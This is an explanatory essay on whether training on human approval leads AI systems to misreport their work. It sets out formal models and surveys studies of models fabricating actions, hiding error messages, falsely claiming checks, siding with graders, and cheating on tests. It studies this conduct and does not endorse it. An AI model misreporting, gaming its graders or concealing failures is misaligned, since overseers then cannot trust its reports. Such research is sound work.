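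$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{checked})}{\pi^*(\text{invented})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{checked})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{invented})}$$

If the starting model produced that report by checking in four out of five cases, the trained model does too, even if high ratings make the report a hundred times more common.

Usually, though, checking and inventing produce different text. An invented report has no gaps, never fails because a file is missing, and takes less time. Any of these can give invention a higher average reward. But if raters recognise some of the wrong figures, checking can get the higher reward, even though nobody sees it happen. This may be why Search Arena users preferred the model with web search on factual questions.

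### The price of admitting a gap

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A system writes reports on many towns' wells. In 70% of towns it can check every figure, and in the rest some laboratory sheets are missing. Raters give 1.0 to a report that claims every figure was checked and 0.6 to one that admits gaps. A system that always checks and reports honestly earns

$$0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.88$$

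while one that claims success regardless earns 1.0.

Suppose the ratings are fair whenever the report is honest, but a false claim is really worth $-0.5$, because a town may rely on figures that nobody confirmed. The true value of always claiming success is then

$$0.7 \times 1.0 + 0.3 \times (-0.5) = 0.55$$

Training that moves the system from being honest to always claiming success raises its ratings by 0.12 and lowers its true value by 0.33. A developer watching only the ratings would think the system had improved.

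The gain from lying is the failure rate times the penalty for admitting failure, here $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. If checking succeeded 95% of the time, the gain would be only 0.02. If it succeeded half the time, the gain would be 0.2. So the pressure to misreport is greatest on hard tasks, where an honest account of what went wrong is also most useful. This pressure disappears if raters score an admitted failure as highly as a claimed success, but they would then overrate incomplete work.

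How far the system moves depends on $\beta$. Once it finds that sheets are missing, a false claim earns a rating of 1.0 and an honest answer earns 0.6, so ideal training multiplies the odds of a false claim by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. If the starting model lies in 1% of these cases, the rate rises to about 3% with $\beta = 0.4$, 36% with $\beta = 0.1$, and 97% with $\beta = 0.05$. Raters who are equally easy to fool can therefore produce a mostly honest model or a mostly dishonest one, depending on $\beta$.

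So far, checking has been free. Suppose the developer deducts 0.02 from the reward for the extra time it takes.

| Way of working | Reward after the deduction | True value, ignoring the time |
|---|---|---|
| Check, and admit any gaps | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Check, and claim success regardless | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Skip the checking, and claim success | 1.00 | −0.50 |

Without the deduction, the last two methods would tie at 1.0 and keep their starting ratio. With it, training favors the method that skips the checks, because running them lowers the score without changing what the report claims. In repair-market terms, the system first overcharges and later undertreats as well.

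With no drift penalty, the best policy never checks. With a penalty, checking can decline slowly. For example, a system that always claims success and initially checks half the time would still check in 40% of runs at $\beta = 0.05$, and in about 2% at $\beta = 0.005$.

A similar problem arises with AI agents that carry out tasks. *TAP* (2026) describes tasks in which acting immediately takes fewer steps and earns more reward than checking for danger first, except in the roughly 10% of episodes where acting does harm. The agents made few checks at first, and these faded during training.

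### What the rater thinks happened

The raters in this example believe whatever the report claims. Lang and colleagues allow for raters who are more or less suspicious. In their model, the AI goes through some sequence of events $s$, and the rater sees only an observation of it, $O(s)$, such as a log file. The rater then assigns a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ to each sequence $s'$ that might lie behind that log. If $G(s)$ is what a sequence is really worth to the rater, it will appear to be worth

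$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Training adjusts a model's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Let $J$ be the average of $G$ over the sequences a policy produces, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$. The developer wants a high $J$, but when each sequence always produces the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects for a high $J_{\text{obs}}$.

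The rater can be wrong in either direction, so Lang and colleagues define two errors:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

$E^+$ measures overestimation and $E^-$ underestimation. A bar over either one means its average under a policy. They then compare a policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$:

- **Deceptive inflation** means $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_0)$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_0)$. The rater overestimates more, and the policy looks better.
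- **Overjustification** means $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_0)$ and $J(\pi) < J(\pi_0)$. The rater underestimates less, but the policy is really worse.

Overjustification is the less obvious failure because the rater does learn something true. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

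The system that always claims success fits the definition of deceptive inflation, which does not require intent. Compared with honest reporting, it raises apparent value from 0.88 to 1.0. It also raises average overestimation from 0 to 0.45, because 30% of its claims are false and raters overestimate each of those by 1.5. However, the formal model leaves out agents that directly tell people what they did, so applying it here requires treating the written report as part of the environment.

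The main theorem assumes that each sequence always produces the same observation. Suppose the truly best policy isn't among those that look best, and RLHF selects a policy that looks best but isn't truly best. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

The reason takes only a few lines. What a policy appears to be worth equals what it is worth plus the overestimation minus the underestimation:

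$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$, so it must have more overestimation ($\bar{E}^+$) or less underestimation ($\bar{E}^-$). More overestimation in a policy that looks better is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation in a policy that is actually worse is overjustification. The same problem affects methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

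### Why suspicion isn't enough

One of the paper's examples shows both failures. An assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The driver alone is worth 1, the driver with CUDA is worth 11, and the driver with a failed attempt at CUDA is worth $-4$. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and if it does, a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt. The rater dislikes hidden failures and values them at $-4 - r$.

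When the log mentions only the driver, the rater believes with probability $p_H$ that the assistant hid a failure, and so estimates the log's value as $1 - p_H(5 + r)$. With $r = 5$, we can compare a trusting rater ($p_H = 0.2$) with a suspicious one ($p_H = 0.8$).

| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True value | Looks to trusting rater | Looks to suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
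| 50% | Try, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try, errors hidden | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 20% | Try, errors visible | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | Try, errors hidden | −5 | 1.4 | −3.4 |

The trusting rater trains the assistant to hide errors in both cases. The suspicious rater gets the right behaviour when CUDA installs half the time. But when it installs only one time in five, the assistant should stop after the driver, and stopping produces the log that the suspicious rater distrusts. Training then favours a visible attempt that will probably fail, so the assistant loses 2 points of true value to avoid looking as if it had hidden something.

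In general, hiding a failure looks better than showing it whenever $p_H < 5/(5 + r)$. If the rater doesn't mind hidden errors more than visible ones ($r = 0$), hiding looks better at any level of suspicion short of certainty. In the paper's simulations of this example, the learned policy switched exactly where the theory predicted.

Lang and colleagues also consider a rater who knows what policy the AI follows and reasons perfectly about it. That rater's errors cancel out on average, so apparent and true value are equal. If the raters of the well reports knew that a system always claimed success, they would value the claim at 0.55, less than the 0.6 they give for admitting a gap, so lying would no longer raise its rating. But if they applied the same discount to an honest system, they would undervalue its true claims of success, and it could get higher ratings by pretending that its checks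 had failed. A model also changes during training, so even a rater who judged last month's version correctly may be wrong about this month's.

### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

A developer could try to allow for what raters believe instead of changing it. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the system really did its checks, and rates the report 0.85. This fits someone who values the report at 1.0 if the system did the checks and at $-0.5$ if it didn't, since $0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.85$. It fits equally well someone who doesn't care whether the system checked and values the report at 0.85 either way. Even a developer who knows the rater's belief exactly can't tell from this rating which of the two gave it.

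Lang and colleagues call what remains unknown the ambiguity, and they characterise it exactly. Let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that averages values over the rater's beliefs, and let $\Gamma$ be the operation that adds up rewards for the separate states in a sequence. Apart from a constant, which makes no difference to the best policy, two sets of values produce the same choices when their difference lies in

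$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The first part contains the differences that average to zero under every belief the rater forms. The second contains the differences that rewards for individual states could produce. If the two parts share only zero, the ratings determine the true values up to that constant, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

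In the CUDA example, the ambiguity can be dangerous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the correct values of 11 and 11 fit the ratings, but so do $-89$ for installing normally and $111$ for installing with errors suppressed, since both pairs average 11. A developer who had a perfect model of the rater's beliefs but trained on the second pair would get an assistant that always suppresses errors.

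Correcting for beliefs still helped in small simulations. Across four versions of the paper's examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory did not determine the outcome.

A bigger practical difficulty is that nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of computer commands. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly each seems present. They mention an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could interpret the evaluators' approval as approval of grasping, and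 reward actual grasping.

Suppose a person values feature $\omega$ at $R_\omega$. The true value of a run $\xi$ and the score the person gives to an observation $o$ are then

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

Here $\lambda_\omega$ is the degree to which the feature is present, and $\epsilon_\omega$ is the degree to which the person believes it is. The developer infers $R$ from the person's beliefs and scores, then applies $R$ to what actually happened.

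This can resolve the ambiguity about the well reports if the rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose a second report looks less convincing, and the rater gives it a 50% chance of having been checked and a score of 0.25. If $x$ is the value of a checked report and $y$ the value of an unchecked one, then

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.85, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.25$$

The only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = -0.5$, so this rater does care. An indifferent rater would have given both reports the same score if they were equally good in other respects. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations span all the combinations of features that can occur.

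The method is demanding because the developer needs to know which features matter to the rater, how strongly the rater believed each was present, and how far each really was. However, Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model can replace an exact copy of the rater's beliefs if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one could, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal features of a large AI model, but this proposal is preliminary and they don't test it.

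### Which habits spread during training

The results so far describe where training would end up if it ran perfectly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe single steps along the way, using an equation that George Price devised in 1970 for evolutionary biology. Let $s$ score how much of a trait an output has, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If each output's score stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

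$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait spreads when the outputs that have it are gaining probability. (Traits measured inside the network need a second term, because the same output's score can change as the network does.)

Suppose that, for the towns with missing laboratory sheets, half of the reports falsely claim success and half admit the gaps. The false reports earn a reward of 1.0 and the others earn 0.6, so the average is 0.8. If a training step multiplies each report's probability by 1 plus its reward minus the average, each false report becomes 20% more likely, and the share of false reports rises from 50% to 60%.

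Training can change how common a trait is even when the reward doesn't depend on it. In a toy simulation, Soubki and colleagues trained a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality that was correlated with the trait, but not on the trait itself. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, an effect they call hitchhiking. The equation also closely tracked how much incorrect hints swayed a small language model on arithmetic problems while it trained on a reward for correct answers alone.

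Hitchhiking can help honest work as well as harm it. A model learns to be careful, even though no one rewards care directly, if careful reports contain fewer of the mistakes raters notice, but it learns to invent reports if invented ones are more complete and better written.

A trait can also be a way of reasoning. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as "a computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". Safety researchers worry about one such pattern, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and acts on that.

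*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simple mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking should win out in training. In each run, the AI either reasons about the grader or goes straight to the task, and it can get better at both. With only one kind of task, reasoning about the grader wins if it starts with a clear advantage and the ordinary skill doesn't improve too quickly, or if it improves much faster than the ordinary skill. Adding more kinds of task can favor reward-seeking, because working out what a grader wants might help with both reading water records and reviewing drug trials, while learning to do the first helps little with the second. With enough variety, reward-seeking wins even if it was rare at the start, provided it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do.

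The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic. For example, it assumes that practicing a task without thinking about the grader doesn't improve the model's performance when it does think about the grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common.

It is less clear whether more varied training would also encourage false claims about the process. The sentence "I checked these figures against the laboratory records" fits almost any report with little change, so a habit of writing it transfers very easily. A habit of opening the sources before writing also transfers. Variety should favour general habits over narrow ones, but which general habit the model learns still depends on the ratings and on how much effort each habit takes.

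Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported signs that it grew during one model's training, but an attempt to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), didn't find it.

### Assumptions that real training breaks

The ratio result describes a finished optimum, and real training stops well before that. On the way there, two methods with equal rewards can drift apart. Consider the simplest case, a model with one adjustable number for each kind of run. After a small step of plain gradient ascent on the reward, the log of the ratio between two equally rewarded methods changes in proportion to

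$$(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r - \bar{r})$$

where $r$ is their shared reward and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all runs. If both methods do better than average, the more common one pulls further ahead. A model that mostly checks its figures would come to check them even more reliably, and a model that mostly invents them would get worse, although raters can't tell the difference in either case. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores rich-get-richer effects of this kind, which make the model's habits before training more important than the ideal formula implies.

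Some behaviours are also easier for a network to change than others, so the reward alone doesn't determine which behaviour changes first. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that a network's internal geometry before reinforcement learning helps explain whether its answers get longer or shorter early in training.

The formula also assumes that the model tries every possible behavior during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that, in practice, the reward can evaluate only what the model does. If a model makes a certain kind of false claim once in a million runs and training lasts 100,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that the claim never appears, in which case no rater can reward it. Ratings also can't teach a model a good method, such as phoning the laboratory, if it never tries that method during training.

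Perhaps the most important omission is generalisation between prompts. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so learning to write one report can affect how it writes the next. Suppose a model checks its figures in a thousand reports, writes "I checked these figures" in each, and is rewarded by raters every time. The training may make the model more likely to check, more likely to write the sentence, or both. If it mainly reinforces writing the sentence, the model could start doing so when it has no records to check, even though no rater ever rewarded a false claim.

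## Do trained models misreport how they did their work?

To find out whether models falsely claim to have done work, researchers only need to compare what a model wrote with a record of what it did. Finding out whether training on approval causes the false claims is much harder, because it requires at least two versions of a model that differ only in that training. Most of the well-known examples are relevant only to the first question.

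### Claims about work that never happened

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research group, reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model couldn't run code in these tests, but it claimed to have run some on a laptop and copied the results into its answer. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) quotes Transluce's finding that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defends the fabrications when users challenge them. The laptop claim was obviously false, because a language model has no laptop. A claim such as "I checked these figures against the laboratory records" is harder to judge, because a model with the right tools could have done it.

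O'Brien and colleagues found older examples in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The WildChat chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not access the web or execute code, so any claim that it had opened a page or run a program was false.

They used language models to search 11,429 conversations about Python for requests that the chatbot couldn't carry out, then read the likely ones themselves and kept 450. One user had asked the chatbot to test its code if it could, and it described the code as "tested against another website to ensure functionality". Another asked about a documentation page, and the chatbot listed key points for a different method from the one on the page. A third gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a program and displayed an invented output with two combinations. Both add up to 389,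 but one includes a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list.

The chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in 31% of the 450 conversations. In the other 69%, some answers came with a warning and others offered a program for the user to run, so not all were fabrications. O'Brien and colleagues didn't count fabrications, and they missed some refusals because they searched for set phrases.

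The refusal rate was 63% when people wanted a picture or another non-text output, 36% when they wanted code run, and 25% when they wanted the chatbot to read a web page. A text-only chatbot can fake having read something much more easily than it can fake a picture. The labelling rules explain part of the gap, because O'Brien and colleagues left out requests for pictures where the user seemed happy to get a program instead. But they applied the same rule to calculations, where the refusal rate was only 26%. The overall pattern is roughly what the economics of credence goods would predict, with most of the false claims made where the buyer can't detect them.

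Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) carried out a more careful audit in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They gave language models 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. In one condition, the model wrote a program, which the researchers' system ran only after the model had replied. In the other, the model worked out the answer in prose. The model ran nothing while writing in either condition, so it couldn't truthfully report the result of a run.

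Ran and colleagues searched the stored answers from eight model configurations for claims of this kind and found 26 candidates. Two AI annotators sorted real fabrications from statements of intent and the like, agreeing on 25 of the 26. Two human experts then read every answer the annotators had classed as fabricated, together with the program and its actual output. They confirmed ten cases, eight from ClimateGPT, a family of models adapted to climate science, and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. They found none in the frontier models.

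Eight configurations, 436 problems, two conditions and three runs would make about 21,000 answers, so ten cases is roughly one in 2,000. Ran and colleagues point out that this is a lower bound, because they searched for particular wording and didn't look at the models' reasoning. A model also has much less occasion to describe its work when solving a textbook problem with a numerical answer than when writing a report on a town's wells.

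Stronger models sometimes misdescribed their method instead. One problem about a plume of emissions required a set of coefficients associated with Turner. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, claimed to use Turner's coefficients but calculated with a different set, by Briggs, so someone who had asked for Turner's method would think they had got it. Ran and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it is the same kind of failure as the literature review that was supposed to come from three named databases.

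Models also overstate what their work achieved. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye's answer to the title's question is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", because the agents' write-ups made the results sound better than they were. This is slightly different from misreporting how the work was done, since a write-up can describe every experiment accurately and still exaggerate the findings.

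Both old and new models sometimes misreport how they did their work, but nobody has a good estimate of how often. None of these studies compared a model before and after training on approval.

### A test of what approval does

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their first task, the model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. They trained one version with a general reward model, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments.

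The second task was programming. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments to build a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their raters also relied mostly on two or three simple tests.

They then hired people to judge answers to 250 questions for each task, without telling them which version of the model had written each answer. The 35 readers could consult the story but had only three minutes per question. The average story is about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which is too long to read in that time. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

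| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more accurate than before. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people judged its story answers less accurately than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

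The model made up evidence both before and after training. The untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In response to a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported its wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and a rater wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. Training seems to have made fabrication more convincing, but Wen and colleagues don't report that it became more common.

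Rewarding the model for correct answers instead made it more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This control suggests that the harm came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they ran its code for the story task, the model learned to pick either A about 98% of the time or B about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Before training, the model already picked B 88.5% of the time.

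They traced the problem to the stories, which the code cut off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the questions. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but no part of the story.

If a model can't work out the right answer and its judge can't recognise it, the model can raise its score only by arguing better. Chandna and colleagues consider these conditions major bugs that any developer would try to avoid. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full story either. They reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction.

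The corrected experiment used Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2 because it can take in much longer texts. Both the model and the reward model received the full story, and the model was made to reason before answering. During training with the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose too, so the higher scores came largely from correct answers.

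Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the new model but with the text missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the story rather than from the better model. They say reward hacking had already disappeared in this version, but they define it as rising reward with falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues' main complaint was that approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same, which seems to have happened in this run too.

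Chandna and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their reanalysis. They had little computing time, reran only one of the three settings, and didn't repeat the study with human raters. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This may have pushed the model towards the dense programs that raters found hard to read, though they didn't test it.

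They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. But they object that Wen and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary training with paid annotators.

That objection seems right for questions about stories, because a developer can easily show the reward model the story. It is weaker for questions about how a report was produced. A rater who sees only a finished report on the wells is like the judge without the story, but the model can usually open the laboratory's records, whereas Wen and colleagues' model could not recover the missing pages. Chandna and colleagues gave the story back to both the model and the judge. So neither experiment shows what a model with the full story learns from a judge without it, which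 is the case that matters most for false accounts of work.

### A shop assistant that knows more than the customer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to that case. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for its truth. In the experiment's simulated shop, an AI assistant has a table of each product's features, while the customer can see only the price. A customer might ask for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant's table might show that the cheapest television has 8K, show that it doesn't, or lack that information.

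Liang and colleagues tested small open models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model then classified what each answer claimed about the feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
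| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained assistant usually said yes, whatever was in its table. The training would have looked successful to a company that checked only the ratings, because more than 80% of the assistant's answers got the top satisfaction rating of 5, which Liang and colleagues give as a 48% increase.

When the table held no information, the odds of a false claim rose by a factor of 21, from about 0.26 to about 5.5. That increase corresponds to a reward lead of about $3\beta$ for false claims under the formula for ideal training.

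Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had become confused about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to an option as its belief, $p$. They then compared $p$ with what it claimed, $y$, which is 1 if the model called a statement true and 0 if it called it false. Their measure of indifference to truth is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A model whose claims follow its beliefs closely scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1. Training raised the score by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still largely had the facts but was less committed to reporting them.

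They used another AI judge to look for misleading language more generally. In the shop, unsupported claims rose by 56% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 58%. Paltering also harmed customers' decisions nearly twice as much as before. A system that opened one of forty laboratory sheets would be paltering if it wrote "I consulted the laboratory's records."

The increases were much smaller elsewhere, at 8% to 10% on a test covering 100 kinds of AI assistant and 4% to 10% on political questions. These figures are also less reliable than the ones in the table, because such language is much harder to identify than a claim that a television has 8K. The people Liang and colleagues asked to identify it agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance, although the AI judge usually matched the majority.

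This is the best evidence here that training on approval can cause false statements, because the model faced the same situations before and after training. Unlike in the story experiments, the assistant could see the truth and the customer couldn't. However, the models were small, and the reward was the customer's satisfaction before they had used the product. The false claims were also about televisions and phones rather than the assistant's own work. A model that learns to claim 8K resolution without evidence could plausibly learn to claim it ran a check that it never ran, but Liang and colleagues didn't test that.

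### Siding with the grader and copying a teammate

A reward-seeking model can misreport its work without having a specific habit of lying about it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

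This comparison is better evidence about cause than a collection of examples from finished models, because the versions came from different stages of the same training run. But it covered only one run, and the attempt to find the same trend in Olmo 3 failed. The result is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader. It doesn't show that human approval has any special role, since a grader can also be an automatic test.

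Approval can still influence a model after training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

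Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, so the example itself seems to have mattered more than whether it was accepted. Vaid measured cheating rather than false reports, but the same thing might happen with reports. An agent that reads a teammate's false claim to have run the tests has an example to copy.

### Could something other than approval explain it?

Some false accounts may imitate what people write. Programmers often write that they ran something on their laptop, usually because they did, and language models learn from large amounts of such text. A user once complained that o3 claimed to have needed a weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. A person might well have needed a weekend to read them, and it is hard to see why a rater would reward the claim, since most people would rather have the answer in 36 seconds.

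Imitation can't fully explain the false claims in the shop, which became several times more common after training, but it helps explain where they started. The untrained assistant already claimed the feature in 21% of the cases where it had no information, and Wen and colleagues' model invented evidence before anyone rewarded it for doing so. Human writing contains many sentences about having checked things, and approval can then make a model produce such sentences more often.

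Another possibility is that the model doesn't know what it did. When a language model does a sum without a calculator, nothing in the conversation records how it got the number. Transluce suggested that o3 may also have this problem because OpenAI's reasoning models lose access to their earlier reasoning as a conversation goes on. If a user later asks where a figure came from, the model has to guess. GPT-5.5 may likewise have misremembered whose coefficients it was using, which a person can do without meaning to deceive.

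A model's later confession doesn't settle whether it knew its original report was false, because chatbots also back down under pressure when they were right the first time. In one WildChat conversation, a user playing a chess-style game asked the chatbot to call a random function to choose the rook's moves. The chatbot reported the numbers that the function had supposedly returned, but after several questions it conceded that they were "purely hypothetical examples".

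Liang and colleagues' experiment is more helpful here because the assistant was given the product table, and its answers to multiple-choice questions still partly reflected the facts. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain why it claimed features that the table showed were missing. Ignorance may still explain a model's false accounts of its own work, because the model has no similar record to check unless the developer supplies a log.

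The third rival explanation is training on automatic tests. Recent reasoning models have had a great deal of it, and it can teach a model to get the score by whatever means the test allows. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't settle on a result. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if they were excluded. Excluding them left no attempts at several of the long tasks.

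These numbers don't give a rate of cheating, and METR warns that the rate depends on the wording of the prompt and the task. OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, that the model sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Cheating isn't the same as misreporting, because a model could exploit a faulty test and say so. But a model that cheats has something to hide, and a test that scores only the result doesn't reward it for admitting it.

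Wen and colleagues' programming experiment also belongs partly under this explanation. Its reward came from two automatic tests, although people often read it as evidence about human approval. The trained model wrote incorrect programs that passed every test its raters thought of, including tests it had never seen in training. If human raters had run the same two tests to set the reward, the result would presumably have been much the same, so what a grader checks may matter more than whether the grader is a person.

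Researchers can't separate these explanations by studying finished commercial models, because developers have usually trained them on human text, human preferences and automatic tests, one after another. They would need to train several copies of one starting model, each with a different reward, on tasks where a log records every search and every run of code. They could then count how often each copy claimed to have made a check that wasn't in its log. If the copies made false claims no more often than the starting model, imitation or poor self-knowledge would be the likelier cause. If false claims rose only in the copy trained on raters' approval of the finished text, approval would be the cause. A similar rise in the copy trained on automatic tests would suggest that any reward that ignores the log can cause false claims, whether it comes from people or tests.

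## Does approval-based training encourage plagiarism?

A model can also win approval by presenting somebody else's work as its own. Suppose the assistant that wrote the pharmacist's review of melatonin had learned from a doctoral student's thesis on the same subject. It might reproduce three pages of the thesis, which is verbatim copying. It might restate in new words the student's way of grouping the trials and her explanation of why they disagree, which is uncredited reuse of ideas. Or it might pick up only her short paragraphs and dry asides, which is imitation of style.

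Copying the student's words or reusing her ideas is plagiarism if the review doesn't credit her. Imitating her style isn't plagiarism, although passing the result off as her work would be a kind of forgery. Copyright law protects wording but not ideas or style, so an assistant that restated the student's whole argument without naming her would be plagiarising but probably not infringing her copyright.

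The assistant may have no record of where its explanation came from, and the pharmacist may never have heard of the student. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, calls this "automated plagiarism" because the way the model generates text can omit credit without anyone intending it. The word seems right for the output, since the student loses the same credit whether or not anyone intended it. Intent matters more for deciding whom to punish. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI assisted research writing* (2026) lists retraction, loss of funding, dismissal and revoked degrees among the penalties for research misconduct, which would be harsh on someone who had no way of knowing the source.

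### Scoring novelty and looking for sources

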